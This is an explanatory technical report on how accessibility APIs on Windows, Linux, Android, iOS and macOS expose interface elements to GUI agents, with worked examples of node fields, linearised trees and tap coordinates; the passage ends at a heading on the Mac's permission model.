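# Accessibility APIs as an Information Channel for AI Agents That Operate Software

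## What an accessibility tree is and how an agent reads one

An accessibility API is an operating-system interface through which applications describe their controls to assistive software such as screen readers, which turn the contents of a screen into speech or braille for blind users. The API returns an accessibility tree, a hierarchy of interface elements in which a button, field or label has an entry with its type, name, state and position.

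The same tree is useful to GUI agents, which are AI systems that operate software through its graphical interface, clicking, tapping and typing much as a person would. A GUI agent can observe the screen as an image, an accessibility tree or both. An agent that receives only the image is called a screenshot-only agent.

### The agent's loop

An agent observes, chooses a target, acts and observes again. *Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei et al., 2024), a benchmark of data-engineering tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, formalizes this loop. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, which consists of the user's instruction together with a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. A language model then produces an action aₜ, such as a click at a pixel position or typed text. The action moves the computer into a new state sₜ₊₁, from which the agent gets its next observation oₜ₊₁. The loop ends when the agent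 declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps. In decision-theory terms, this process is *partially observable*, because neither a screenshot nor a tree contains everything that matters about the machine, such as whether an edited file has been saved to disk.

The model also receives little information about earlier steps. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that spans six platforms, allows 300 steps on most tasks but by default supplies only the three most recent ones as history. The agent therefore has to rely mostly on the current observation.

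Suppose a user asks an agent to send a finished email. The model has to decide to press "Send" and then find "Send" on the screen. The second step is called grounding, which means matching an intended target to an element or a position. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), a software layer that gives existing agents access to a Mac's accessibility data, separates grounding from acting and adds an explicit check afterwards, so its loop is observe, ground, act, verify. This separation is meant to make failures easier to diagnose. When an agent goes straight from screenshot to click and the email isn't sent, the cause could be an outdated observation, the wrong target, a miscalculated position or an application that failed to respond, and the record of the run may not show which.

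### Providers, clients and nodes

Accessibility APIs exist because a blind user cannot see that a blue rectangle at the bottom of a window is a button. The program that drew the rectangle has that information, and the API gives it a standard way to pass it on. Legal pressure also contributed to the development of these APIs. When Brown and Engber presented Apple's new accessibility APIs to developers in 2002, they gave special attention to Section 508, the US rules on accessible technology in federal agencies.

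Accessibility APIs serve other tools besides screen readers. Chromium's *Accessibility Overview*, from the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, also lists voice control, screen magnifiers, switch devices for people who cannot use a keyboard, automated tests and password managers. Microsoft's *UI Automation Clients Overview* describes testing tools that "drive" other applications through the API instead of the mouse and keyboard, a long-established method that GUI agents can also use.

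Microsoft's terms for the two sides of an accessibility API have spread to other systems. The application, which supplies the information, is the *provider*, and the screen reader or agent is the *client*. A typical client starts at the root of the tree and requests each element's children. The provider also sends *events* when something changes, such as when a field gains focus, and the client can send *actions*, which are requests to change the interface.

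Operating systems do much of the provider's work for application developers. Microsoft's *UI Automation Providers Overview* explains that Windows comes with a provider for every standard control. Apple's *Accessibility Programming Guide for OS X* describes the same arrangement on the Mac, where a standard button's accessibility label defaults to its visible title. Custom controls need more work from the developer. Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works* gives the example of an album picker in which covers fly past in three dimensions. The toolkit may treat the whole picker as a single element, so the developer must write code that presents it as a list with one child per album, each with its own role, name and bounding box. A button that shows only an icon needs just a line or so of code to supply a label, but developers do not always write it.

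Each element in the tree is a *node*. W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2022), a draft specification from the web's standards body, lists what the APIs carry: descriptive properties, passing states, events, available actions, relationships between elements, and text. Three properties matter most to an agent. The *role* is the kind of control, the *name* is what the control is called, and the *state* is its condition, such as checked or disabled. For the email's "Send" button, with invented but realistic numbers, the node might hold this:

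```
role:     button
name:     Send
state:    enabled
bounds:   left 1180, top 640, width 80, height 32
actions:  press
parent:   window "New message"
```

Operating systems store these properties differently. In UI Automation, the current Windows interface, a button's content in one toolkit, its caption in another and the alternative text of a web image all become the Name property, according to Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview*. On the Mac, according to W3C, a name goes into one of two properties, depending on whether it is visible on the screen. Android has no role as such, so a client reads the element's class name instead. A name can also come from a neighbouring element. In a web form where the word "Age" stands beside an empty box, the box's node may contain only a pointer to the word's node.

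### One button, several forms

In a screenshot, the same "Send" button is a patch of 80 by 32 pixels, or 2,560 colour values, and a vision model has to work out where the button ends and the rest of the picture begins. Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image, can find the word and return a box around it, but it does not show whether the word belongs to a button or to a sentence in the email. As Liu and colleagues point out, it also does not show whether the button is enabled or what change on the screen would confirm that the press worked. A person usually guesses all this from shading and layout, and a vision model has to do the same.

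For a language model to read the tree, a program first flattens it into lines of text, a *linearised tree*. In the format that Cao and colleagues use, the button would become one row:

```
tag,          name,  position,      size,      text
push-button,  Send,  (1180, 640),   (80, 32),  ''
```

The row leaves out the node's state and its link to the parent window. Without the state, an agent reading the row cannot tell an enabled "Send" from a disabled one, even if the API returned that information. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a busy application can expose thousands of nodes, so some pruning is hard to avoid. Cao and colleagues cap the tree at 5,000 tokens. If pruning removes the row for "Send", an agent with no screenshot cannot tell that the button exists. An agent's failure with a linearised tree may therefore be caused by the flattening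 rather than the accessibility API.

To press the button with a *coordinate click*, a simulated click at a pixel position, the agent needs a point inside it. The usual choice is the centre, which follows from the bounds:

x = 1180 + 80 / 2 = 1220  
y = 640 + 32 / 2 = 656

The agent clicks at (1220, 656), and the system delivers the click to whatever is at that point, even if a dialog has since opened over the button. An agent that relies only on screenshots doesn't have the button's bounds, so it must estimate the centre from the image. It may also need to convert the coordinates. A Mac with a high-resolution screen may draw two pixels for each unit of its coordinate system, so the centre of "Send" is at pixel (2440, 1312) in the screenshot, but the mouse has to go to (1220, 656). Liu and colleagues describe mixing such coordinate systems as a common cause of failure.

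With a *semantic action*, the client requests one of the node's listed actions without giving a position. On the Mac the request is AXPress, on Windows it goes through an interface named Invoke, and inside Chromium it is called "do default", because it also serves controls for which "click" would be the wrong word. The request still reaches "Send" if the window has moved since the last observation, but it works only if the provider has implemented the action. After either kind of press, the agent should look again to see whether the message window has closed.

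How an agent observes and how it acts are separate choices. The agents in *Spider2-V* can read the accessibility tree but act through simulated mouse and keyboard input, so they use the tree mainly to get accurate coordinates.

*Set-of-mark* combines the two observations. A program draws numbered boxes around candidate elements on the screenshot, and the model answers with a number instead of a position. If "Send" is box 17, the model writes a click on 17 and the program substitutes (1220, 656). In Cao and colleagues' version, the boxes come from the accessibility tree, and the same numbers appear as an extra column in the linearised tree. Set-of-mark can therefore look like a visual method even when every box comes from the tree. Shen and colleagues, who treat it as an optional aid, warn that the boxes can clutter the image and draw the model toward marked regions that are irrelevant to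 the task.

### The interfaces and their history

Microsoft released the first of these interfaces, Microsoft Active Accessibility (MSAA), as an add-on to Windows 95. CODE Magazine's *Windows Automation API 3.0 Overview* dates the release to 1996, while Campbell (2023), in *A new accessibility architecture for modern free desktops*, dates it to 1997. Campbell dates its successor, UI Automation, to 2005. It arrived with Windows Vista and .NET Framework 3.0. Apple introduced its accessibility API for the Mac in Mac OS X 10.2, according to PFiddlesoft, which makes tools for Mac developers. The iPhone has its own accessibility API. Since version 1.6 in 2009, Android has let developers build accessibility services, which are background programs that receive events from the user interface. Version 4.0 also let them query the hierarchy of elements on the screen. The Linux counterpart is the Assistive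 Technology Service Provider Interface (AT-SPI), which a team led by Sun Microsystems designed for the GNOME desktop in the early 2000s.

*Spider2-V* takes its accessibility trees from AT-SPI, as does OSWorld, the benchmark from which its environment derives. On Linux, applications traditionally implement an interface named ATK, and a second interface, AT-SPI, collects the results and relays them to clients. The developer page *AT SPI2* explains that the messages travel over D-Bus, a general channel for communication between Linux programs, where each application's controls form a tree of addresses. A Python library gives researchers access to all this in a few lines of code. Any application can also read from and act on any other, which another developers' page, *Revamping the GTK accessibility stack?*, lists among the design's serious problems.

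Campbell, who has written a Windows screen reader and worked on accessibility at Microsoft, sees an older flaw in AT-SPI, MSAA and most similar APIs. The client has to *pull* information from the application one node at a time, sometimes one property at a time, and each request is a round trip between two programs. UI Automation and AT-SPI reduce the problem by caching recent answers but don't remove it. A screen reader can often get by with the element under the user's finger or cursor, but an agent that wants a full linearised tree at every step has to request far more. Campbell also notes that if an application freezes, a screen reader can learn nothing about its window, while a sighted user still sees the last frame it drew. An agent that reads the tree would have the same disadvantage compared with one that uses screenshots. Campbell proposes that applications instead *push* a complete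 tree to clients and then send only the changes, a design that GNOME's *Next-generation accessibility architecture* sets out in more detail.

### The browser's tree and the DOM

Web pages add another tree. A browser turns a page's HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a hierarchy of every element, attribute and piece of text in the markup, and then, as MDN's *Accessibility tree* describes, builds the accessibility tree from it. It can do so because much of HTML already has a meaning that the browser recognises: a button element is a button. Where the markup lacks that meaning, developers can add it with ARIA, a set of attributes for the purpose. Suppose that the email program is a web page and that its "Send" button is this:

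```
<div role="button">Send</div>
```

This element is a *div*, a general-purpose container, in the DOM, but the accessibility tree lists it as a button named "Send" because the W3C rules give the ARIA role precedence over the native one. If the developer leaves out the role and makes the container clickable with a script, the page can look the same, but the tree will have no button.

The two trees also differ in what they include. The examples below follow Chromium's account, with a column added for the screenshot.

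| Part of the page | In the screenshot | In the DOM | In the accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | yes | yes | yes |
| Sidebar that the developer has marked "aria-hidden" | yes | yes | no |
| Menu that a style rule keeps from display | no | yes | no |
| Number that the browser generates before a list item | yes | no | yes |

The DOM therefore gives an agent hidden menus and layout containers along with the content, while the accessibility tree gives it something closer to what a screen-reader user would hear. In Chromium, the tree an agent reads may trail the page by a fraction of a second, because the browser runs each page in a separate, restricted process and answers accessibility requests from a stored copy of the tree.

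### The trade-off

Shen and colleagues make the screenshot their default observation because it is available on every platform and has the same form everywhere. It also covers surfaces that have little or no structure to expose, such as drawing canvases, video timelines and remote desktops. In some *OS-Omni* tasks, for example, the agent works at a desktop computer on which one window mirrors the screen of an Android phone. A screenshot of the desktop shows the phone's buttons, but the desktop's accessibility tree should have a node for the window and none for the buttons inside, because the phone's applications are providers to Android and not to the desktop.

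The tree gives an agent each element's exact bounds, role and current state, which the agent could only infer from pixels, and often an action it can request directly. But using the tree depends on what each developer has supplied, on the client having permission to read it, and on a linearised form short enough for the model to use. Liu and colleagues' software combines the tree with the screenshot. It tries the accessibility node first, then text found by OCR, and relies on the model's own reading of the image for whatever remains.

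## What Android's accessibility service exposes

An Android app normally cannot read another app's controls. The main exception is an *accessibility service*, which can read and operate most of what is on the screen. TalkBack, Android's screen reader, is an accessibility service, and an AI agent installed on the phone can use the same interface. An agent running on a computer can use Android's debugging tools instead.

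Google extends this interface with most Android releases and gives each version an *API level*. Level 14 is Android 4.0, from 2011, and level 36 is Android 16, from 2025. A phone with an older version lacks the newer fields and actions, so an agent's developer has to know which level introduced each one.

### From installation to the first node

Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service*, a guide on Google's site for app developers, sets out the first steps. The developer writes a class that extends AccessibilityService and lists it in the app's manifest, the file that describes an app's components to the system. The manifest entry includes a permission that prevents anything except Android itself from connecting to the service. A configuration file then declares what the service will do. For an agent, it might include these lines:

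```
accessibilityEventTypes    typeAllMask
notificationTimeout        100
canRetrieveWindowContent   true
canPerformGestures         true
canTakeScreenshot          true
```

The last three lines declare separate capabilities. A service that leaves out canRetrieveWindowContent still receives events but cannot read the tree. A service needs little code beyond this. Google's tutorial *Developing an Accessibility Service for Android* builds a simple working one from four files and about 200 lines.

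According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityService* reference page, Android starts an accessibility service only when the user explicitly turns it on in the device settings. The service then runs until the user turns it off or it disables itself. The same page restricts these services to helping people with disabilities, and Google applies this restriction to agents through its app-store policy.

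Android sends a running accessibility service an event whenever something of a requested type happens, such as a click, a scroll, a change of text or a new window. The service can limit these events to particular apps. It can use an event to retrieve the node that caused it, but only while that node's window is still active. Android Developers' *Create your own accessibility service (Views)* explains that if the window has closed, the service gets nothing back and has to handle the missing node.

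An agent usually needs the whole screen, so it calls getRootInActiveWindow (added in API level 16) to get the root of the active window. The active window is the one the user is touching or, if there is none, the one with input focus. The on-screen keyboard and the other half of a split screen are separate windows, so an agent that reads only the active window will miss them. Since API level 21, getWindows has returned a list of windows, ordered from front to back. The list leaves out windows that a sighted user could not interact with, so when a dialog blocks the screen, the agent loses access to the buttons in the window behind it. A screenshot of the whole screen still shows those buttons, often only slightly dimmed.

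From the root, the service visits each node's children in turn:

```
walk(node, depth):
    if node is missing, stop
    record depth, class, text, content description, bounds
    for each child of node:
        walk(child, depth + 1)
```

Any of these requests may require a round trip to the app that owns the window, an overhead that Campbell criticises in accessibility APIs generally. Android reduces this overhead by caching and by fetching nearby nodes in advance. Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo* reference page gives the maximum batch size as 50 nodes. Since API level 33, a service can also choose whether the batch starts with ancestors, siblings or descendants. Descendants are the natural choice for an agent that reads from the root down.

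Each node is a read-only snapshot, and the app can change the screen at any time after it is taken. A service can update a node with the refresh method, which returns false if the element is no longer in the screen's hierarchy. The value 100 in the configuration above limits events of one type to one per 100 milliseconds, and Android Developers suggests treating the interval as a test of whether events have settled down. From API level 33, a service can also turn off most system animations, which makes window-change events arrive sooner and shortens the period in which an agent might read a half-finished screen.

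### The fields of a node

An AccessibilityNodeInfo object represents one node. It has several dozen fields, but agents rely mainly on these:

| Field | API level | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 14 | Text that the element displays or contains |
| Content description | 14 | Label that the developer supplies, needed above all where an element shows no text |
| Class name | 14 | Kind of control, such as android.widget.Switch |
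| Bounds in screen | 14 | Left, top, right and bottom edges |
| Clickable, enabled, scrollable, checked | 14 | Yes or no for each |
| Visible to user | 16 | Yes or no |
| Resource identifier | 18 | Developer's internal name, such as com.example.clock:id/on_off |
| Editable | 18 | Yes or no |
| Hint text | 26 | Prompt that a text field shows while empty |
| State description | 30 | State in words, such as "On" |

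Android has no single field for an element's name. The sample code in Android Developers' guide uses the text, or the content description if there is no text, and an agent can do the same. An empty search box may return its hint, "Search", as its text, and an agent could conclude that someone has already typed it. A separate flag, available from API level 26, marks text that is only a hint.

Resource identifiers are useful because they stay the same when the app changes language. Their main purpose is automated testing, and a service receives them only if it sets a flag in its configuration. An identifier may match several elements on the screen. Rows in a list normally come from the same template, so every row's switch has the same identifier.

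A service can also search for nodes by text or identifier without walking the tree. The text search ignores case and matches any part of the text, so a search for "send" would return "Send", "Resend code" and "Sender". The identifier search requires the full name, including the app's package.

The "checked" field was yes-or-no until API level 36, which added a third value for a box whose sub-options are only partly selected. The same level added fields for whether a menu is expanded and whether a form requires an entry. Apps have been able to mark a node's data as sensitive since level 34.

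The bounds are screen coordinates, and they change if the user has magnified the screen. Android Developers give an example with a magnification of 2 and an offset of 200 in both directions. An element with its top left corner at (10, 10) and its bottom right corner at (100, 100) then has these edges:

left and top: 10 × 2 − 200 = −180  
right and bottom: 100 × 2 − 200 = 0

The element has moved off the top left of the display. An agent that computed its centre would get (−90, −90) and could not tap there, but a semantic action could still reach the control.

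### How different interfaces produce nodes

Controls from Android's standard View toolkit mostly fill in their own accessibility nodes. A button supplies its caption as text, its class as android.widget.Button and a click action. An image button has no caption, so the developer has to write a content description. If a developer builds a control directly on the toolkit's base class and doesn't specify a more precise class name, the control reports its class as android.view.View, and an agent can't determine its role from that.

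The tree is also simpler than the app's internal layout. A node's parent is the nearest enclosing element that Android treats as important for accessibility, so the tree often omits containers that only arrange other elements.

Some apps draw many controls inside a single view, such as the days in a calendar month. Android lets such a view report *virtual descendants*, which Android Developers describes as imaginary views that exist only for accessibility purposes. The developer can give each day its own text, bounds and actions. If the developer doesn't, the agent gets one node for the whole month. Game boards and drawing surfaces often have the same problem.

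Jetpack Compose, Google's newer interface toolkit, relies on virtual descendants throughout. It draws a screen inside one view and keeps its own *semantics tree*, in which elements declare their text, role and actions. Compose translates this tree into accessibility nodes, so an agent receives much the same information about a standard Compose button as about one built with the older toolkit. The main exception is the resource identifier, which a Compose element has only if the developer gives it a test tag and sets an option to expose such tags. An agent script that finds controls by identifier may therefore fail on a Compose app.

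Web views, the components in which apps display web pages, also produce virtual nodes. The browser engine passes the page's accessibility tree to Android, where an HTML button appears as a node beneath the web view. Since API level 16, a service has been able to request the next HTML element of a given type, such as a button or table.

An app can also embed another program's interface in its own window. Android's search functions do not find nodes inside the embedded interface, because the outer elements hold no information about it. A service can find them by walking through all the children, so an agent that relies on text search could wrongly report a button as missing.

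The documentation defines all these fields, but only audits of real apps can show how well developers fill them in. A node with no text and no content description is still valid. Google warns in the documentation that not every interface marks its selectable text and that many apps do not properly support the click action, but it gives no figures for either problem.

### What the service can do

The service can act on a node, on a point of the screen or on the phone as a whole. Android Developers list these methods with the levels that introduced them:

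| Capability | Method or action | API level | Android version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request an action from a node | performAction | 14 | 4.0 |
| Click, long click, scroll | Actions for performAction | 16 | 4.1 |
| Back, Home, recent apps, notifications | performGlobalAction | 16 | 4.1 |
| Replace the text of a field | Action for performAction | 21 | 5.0 |
| Tap, swipe or drag at coordinates | dispatchGesture | 24 | 7.0 |
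| Capture the display | takeScreenshot | 30 | 11 |
| Capture a single window | takeScreenshotOfWindow | 34 | 14 |

The agent's program performs a semantic action by calling performAction with a node and an action such as ACTION_CLICK. The call returns true if the element performed the action, but that does not show that the user's task succeeded. For example, a click on "Send" can return true while the email remains in the outbox. Setting text replaces the whole content of a field, so an agent adding a sentence has to supply the old text along with the new.

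The scroll action moves a list by a distance the app chooses, often a full screen. Since API level 35, a service can specify the amount, so that 0.25 moves the list by a quarter of its visible area, but this works only for elements that declare support for it.

Apps can also define custom actions for their own controls. Android Developers' *AccessibilityAction* distinguishes these actions, which an app can label in words, from the standard actions that the platform's controls handle. For example, a row in an email app might offer an "Archive" action that sighted users reach by swiping. An agent that reads the accessibility tree can find that action even if nothing in the screenshot suggests it.

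Gestures work by position, like the coordinate clicks of a desktop agent. The program describes a path and a duration, such as a swipe from (100, 500) to (500, 500) over half a second, and Android treats it as a touch on the screen. A new gesture cancels any gesture already in progress, including the user's own, so a person and an agent can't comfortably use the same phone at the same time. Some tasks need gestures because the semantic action isn't precise enough. For example, a long click on a node has no position, so it can't drop a pin at a particular point on a map.

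Google also recommends gestures as a fallback. If a click action fails on an element that should be clickable, a service other than a screen reader may send a tap to the same place. An agent can therefore try the semantic action first and tap the centre of the node's bounds if the action returns false. This doesn't catch every failure, because an app can accept the action and do nothing.

Global actions, such as opening quick settings or locking the screen, need no node. Since API level 28, one of them has taken a screenshot the way a user would, but it returns only whether it succeeded. Since level 30, takeScreenshot has returned the image to the service, so an agent can get the tree and the picture from the same component. Android Developers mention supplying machine-learning models that interpret the screen as one use for it. The version that captures one window leaves out anything the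 service has drawn on top, such as the numbered boxes of a set-of-mark display.

Apps can block screenshots by declaring a window secure, as banking apps often do. A service that tries to capture such a window gets an error, which Android Developers' *Class android.accessibilityservice.AccessibilityService* lists as added in API level 34. Declaring a window secure does not by itself remove its nodes from the accessibility tree, so an agent may be able to read an account balance as text even when it cannot take a screenshot.

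### The route through the debug bridge

An agent on a computer can read the same kind of tree without installing an accessibility service. The Android Debug Bridge (ADB) is a command-line tool that connects a computer to a phone or an emulated phone. Three commands are enough to read a screen and tap on it:

```
adb shell uiautomator dump /sdcard/screen.xml
adb pull /sdcard/screen.xml
adb shell input tap 956 560
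```

The first command saves the hierarchy of the active window as an XML file, the second copies the file to the computer, and the third taps a point. A switch in the file looks roughly like this, with some attributes left out:

```
<node text="" content-desc=""
      resource-id="com.example.clock:id/on_off"
      class="android.widget.Switch"
      checked="false" clickable="true" enabled="true"
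      bounds="[880,510][1032,610]" />
```

The fields match those of the on-device service because the dump tool reads accessibility nodes as well. Missing labels are therefore missing from both. The two routes differ mainly in what they require and in what the agent can do with the result:

| | Accessibility service on the phone | Dump over the debug bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Installed app that the user turns on in accessibility settings | Developer options and USB debugging turned on, and a computer that the user has approved |
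| Observation | Live nodes and events | One file per request, without events |
| Actions | Semantic actions, gestures and global actions | Taps, swipes, keys and text through separate commands |
| Typical use | Agents and assistive apps on a person's own phone | Testing and research, often on emulators |

The XML file only describes each node, so an agent cannot use it to send a node a click action. Instead, the agent usually computes a position and taps there. The dump tool also waits for the screen to become idle and can fail while a video or animation keeps changing it. While the tool is connected, Android by default suspends other accessibility services, which could interrupt a screen reader the phone's owner depends on.

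### From nodes to numbered elements

MobileRun, an open-source agent framework formerly called DroidRun, combines the two routes. A companion app on the phone runs an accessibility service and collects the nodes. A program on a computer communicates with the app over the debug bridge and turns the nodes into a numbered list for a language model. Other Android agents use similar lists.

Suppose a user asks such an agent to turn on the 7:00 alarm. The clock app, invented here, shows two alarms on a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high. The service might find these nodes, with indentation marking parents and children:

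```
FrameLayout
  TextView      text "Alarms"
  ImageButton   no text, no content description, clickable
  RecyclerView  scrollable
    ViewGroup   clickable
      TextView  text "06:30"
      Switch    checked, clickable
    ViewGroup   clickable
      TextView  text "07:00"
      Switch    not checked, clickable
  ImageButton   content description "Add alarm", clickable
```

The agent's program walks the tree from the top and gives each element a number. MobileRun's lists have traditionally contained the class, the resource identifier, the text and the bounds. In that layout, with the root left out of the numbering, the two alarms become:

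```
4. ViewGroup: alarm_row, ""   - (0,260,1080,460)
5. TextView:  time, "06:30"   - (48,300,300,420)
6. Switch:    on_off, ""      - (880,310,1032,410)
7. ViewGroup: alarm_row, ""   - (0,460,1080,660)
8. TextView:  time, "07:00"   - (48,500,300,620)
9. Switch:    on_off, ""      - (880,510,1032,610)
```

Neither switch has a name, and both have the same identifier. The model has to infer that number 9 belongs to "07:00" from its place after that line or from its vertical position, 510 to 610, which lies within the same row. In the tree, the time and the switch have the same parent, but a flat list drops that connection. The Android Developers sample code for a task list uses this structure. It starts from the element that caused an event, goes up to the row, reads the label from the first child and the checkbox from the second, and stops if either is missing. That works well for one known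 layout, but a general-purpose agent cannot assume that labels always come first.

Like the desktop row for "Send", the list leaves out state. If the 7:00 alarm were already on, a tap would turn it off. The agent's program can avoid this by adding "checked" or "not checked" to each line, which uses a few more tokens, or by supplying a screenshot.

The model outputs an action such as "click 9". The program then looks up element 9 and taps the centre of its bounds, (956, 560), so the model does not have to produce coordinates.

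An agent that keeps the live node could instead send a click action to the switch and tap only if that fails. Either way, it should read the screen again to check that the switch beside "07:00" is now on.

The overflow button at the top of the screen is harder to identify because its node has no text or content description. The node is clickable and has bounds, so the list can include it as a numbered element and the model can press it, but only its class and position suggest what it might do. In a screenshot, the model would probably recognise a menu from the three vertical dots.

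The coordinates are valid only for the screen the program computed them from. If the list scrolls before the tap, (956, 560) may fall on another alarm's switch. The live node can also end up referring to the wrong alarm, because Android lists reuse row objects that have scrolled out of view. After a long scroll, the old switch may belong to a row that now shows 09:15, and refresh will still succeed because the object is still on the screen. Before clicking, the agent's program would have to check that the row's text is still "07:00".

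## What Apple exposes on the iPhone and the Mac

An iPhone app describes its controls in about as much detail as an Android app does, but iOS has no counterpart to Android's accessibility service. iOS provides these descriptions to Apple's own assistive features, above all the screen reader VoiceOver, and to Apple's testing tools. An agent installed from the App Store therefore cannot read or operate other apps, and researchers mostly rely on the testing tools to have an agent use an iPhone. On the Mac, by contrast, any program with the user's permission can read another application's accessibility tree and press its buttons.

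### What VoiceOver reads

UIKit, Apple's long-standing toolkit for iPhone interfaces, defines a set of accessibility properties that every view and control can fill in. For an iPhone version of the email's "Send" button, with invented numbers, they might hold this:

```
label:             Send
value:             none
traits:            button
hint:              Sends the message to all recipients
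frame:             left 310, top 60, width 60, height 44
activation point:  (340, 82)
```

The label is the element's name, and the value is its current content, such as the text in a field or the setting of a slider. The frame is the element's bounds on the screen. The activation point is where a tap should land, by default the centre of the frame. According to *iOS design criteria*, guidance from the French telecoms company Orange, VoiceOver always speaks the label, value, trait and hint in that order.

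Traits cover both role and state. A greyed-out "Send" button has the traits "button" and "not enabled", and a chosen tab has the trait "selected". But a switch's value shows whether it is on, so a program has to check both the traits and the value to determine a control's state.

As on the Mac, standard controls supply all this by default, according to Apple's *UIAccessibility*, and custom controls do not. In Apple's *Supporting VoiceOver in your app*, the example is a game's score counter. The developer first has to declare the counter an accessibility element and then set its label, and the label has to change whenever the score does:

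```
score.isAccessibilityElement = true
score.accessibilityLabel = "score: \(currentScore)"
```

If the developer runs the second line only once, the display shows 40 points while VoiceOver still reads 0. Apple also warns about a confirmation button that turns from grey to green when the user selects it. VoiceOver does not detect the colour change, so the developer has to add the selected state. In both cases a screenshot would be the better source.

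Developers can also merge elements. Apple's example is a screen with the headings "Name" and "Email" side by side and the person's details below them. VoiceOver reads across, so it speaks both headings before either detail. Developers can fix this by creating one element that combines "Name" with the person's name and has a frame around both. This helps a listener, and it gives a language model the heading and its content on one line. But if a developer merges a row that contains two buttons, the buttons may no longer appear as separate targets.

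Apple's newer toolkit, SwiftUI, infers some of this information from the interface code. Developers add the rest with modifiers, which Apple's *Accessible descriptions* lists. One modifier pairs a label with the element it describes, which could connect "07:00" to its switch in the alarm list from the Android example. Another attaches a description of a chart's data, so VoiceOver can give users figures that a sighted person would have to estimate from the picture.

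Elements can also support actions. Apple's *UIAccessibilityAction* includes requests to activate an element, scroll, or dismiss a dialog. The activation request returns success or failure. A slider with the "adjustable" trait accepts requests to increase or decrease its value. Apps can add custom actions, each with a name and code to run, so an email row can offer "Archive", as on Android.

### Why an installed app cannot read its neighbours

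These properties belong to the provider side of the API. A GUI agent needs the client side, which Apple does not publish for the iPhone. Apple's *Accessibility for UIKit* indexes the toolkit's accessibility calls, which let an app describe its own elements, announce changes and check settings, such as whether VoiceOver is running. The index lists no call that returns another app's elements.

A missing index entry is weak evidence by itself, but other facts about iOS also suggest that one app cannot read another's controls. iOS runs each app in a sandbox that separates it from the others, and the Settings app has no switch to allow such access. Apple's App Store rules also forbid apps to use undocumented interfaces. VoiceOver and Siri are part of Apple's system software and work under different rules.

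If the user starts a screen broadcast, an ordinary app can receive video of whatever is on the display, including other apps. It has no way to tap on those apps, so it could advise the user but not act.

### Test harnesses and simulators

XCUITest is Apple's framework for automatically testing an app's interface. A developer writes a test such as "tap Send, then check that the message window closes". Xcode, Apple's development software for the Mac, installs the test on the phone as a small separate app. While the test runs, iOS lets it read the accessibility elements of the app under test and send touches to that app. The test can target any installed app by its identifier, which makes XCUITest useful for agents.

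For each element, a test can read the type, label, identifier, value and frame, and whether the element is enabled or selected. The type, such as button or switch, shows the element's role more clearly than VoiceOver's traits do. XCUITest's public attributes do not include hints or custom actions, so an agent that relies on those attributes would not learn that the email row offers "Archive".

A test normally runs a fixed list of steps, but an agent has to choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. WebDriverAgent allows this by running as an XCUITest test that stays open and acts as a small web server on the phone. A program on a computer sends it a command, such as "find the element labelled Send", and WebDriverAgent carries it out through XCUITest. Facebook originally developed WebDriverAgent, and the open-source project Appium now maintains it. Appium uses the same style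 of commands for iOS, Android and other systems, so one agent program can control several platforms.

The requirements depend on whether the agent uses a physical iPhone or the simulator, which runs a version of iOS on a Mac:

| | Simulator | Physical iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Mac with Xcode | Normally a Mac with Xcode |
| Signing | No developer certificate | WebDriverAgent needs a signature from an Apple developer account; with a free account it expires after seven days |
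| Settings on the phone | None | Trust in the computer, Developer Mode (since iOS 16) and UI automation |
| Connection | On the same Mac | USB cable, or a network after pairing |
| Apps | Apple's built-in apps and apps that a developer has built for the simulator | Also apps from the App Store |

These steps are routine for a developer but unrealistic for most phone owners. The last row matters most for research because a simulator cannot install banking, shopping or messaging apps from the App Store.

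Apple has recently made physical phones and simulators easier to manage together. According to *WWDC 2026*, a blog post by Bitrise, which sells build automation, Xcode 27 replaces the Simulator app with Device Hub, and Apple's command-line tool for physical devices now manages simulators too. In Apple's 2026 session on Device Hub, a presenter clicks and scrolls on a live display of a device's screen, which works the same way for a phone and a simulator. iClarified (2026) reports that coding agents in Xcode can use the simulator through Device Hub to check the apps they write.

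### Reading another application on the Mac

On the Mac, Apple does publish the client side. Its central object is the AXUIElement, a reference to one element in another application. Docs.rs' *List of all items*, an index of the functions available in Rust, includes calls that create a reference to an application, read an element's attributes, find the element at a position and perform an action. Another call reads several attributes at once, which reduces the round trips that Campbell criticises. An agent that also takes screenshots can guess a point from the image and then use the search by position to find which element is there.

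Apple's *Accessibility Objects and the Accessibility Hierarchy*, a retired 2015 document about an older version of the provider's side, describes a hierarchy with the application at the top and its windows and menu bar as its children. The containers in between are often missing, because applications mark elements as "ignored" if users never handle them, and leave them out of what they report. Since OS X 10.10, developers have been able to describe their controls with a newer API that Apple designed to resemble the iPhone's.

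An agent mainly needs these attributes:

| Attribute | Content for a "Send" button |
|---|---|
| AXRole | AXButton |
| AXTitle | "Send", if the word appears on the button |
| AXDescription | "Send", if the button shows only an icon |
| AXEnabled | True or false |
| AXPosition and AXSize | Top left corner, width and height |
| AXParent and AXChildren | Links to neighbouring elements |

A program that searches only titles will miss a button with an icon, even if the button is correctly labelled. Apple notes that if the developer supplies neither a title nor a description, an assistive application can describe the control only as "button".

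The client can change an application by setting an attribute that the provider allows it to change, such as a slider's value, or by requesting an action. The 2015 document defines only nine standard actions, among them press, increment, show menu and raise window. These are deliberately general. A "Print" button supports "press" rather than a "print" action, so the agent has to work out from the button's name what pressing it will do.

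The Mac's tree is particularly useful for menus. Apple's scripting guide *Automating the User Interface* shows how a short script can list Safari's menus and then choose "Pin Tab" from the Window menu by name. Another example reaches an item inside a submenu. In a screenshot, a closed menu shows only its title, so an agent that relies only on screenshots would have to open each menu to find out what it contains.

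Trees can be deep, and some tools read only the upper levels. The documentation of agent-native, a command-line tool for agents on the Mac, gives a default limit of five to eight levels, depending on the command. An agent won't see a control below that level unless it raises the limit. A more basic limit is that a client can use only what the application's developers make available, according to CommandPost's *hs.axuielement*, the manual of a scripting module for the same API.

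### The Mac's permission

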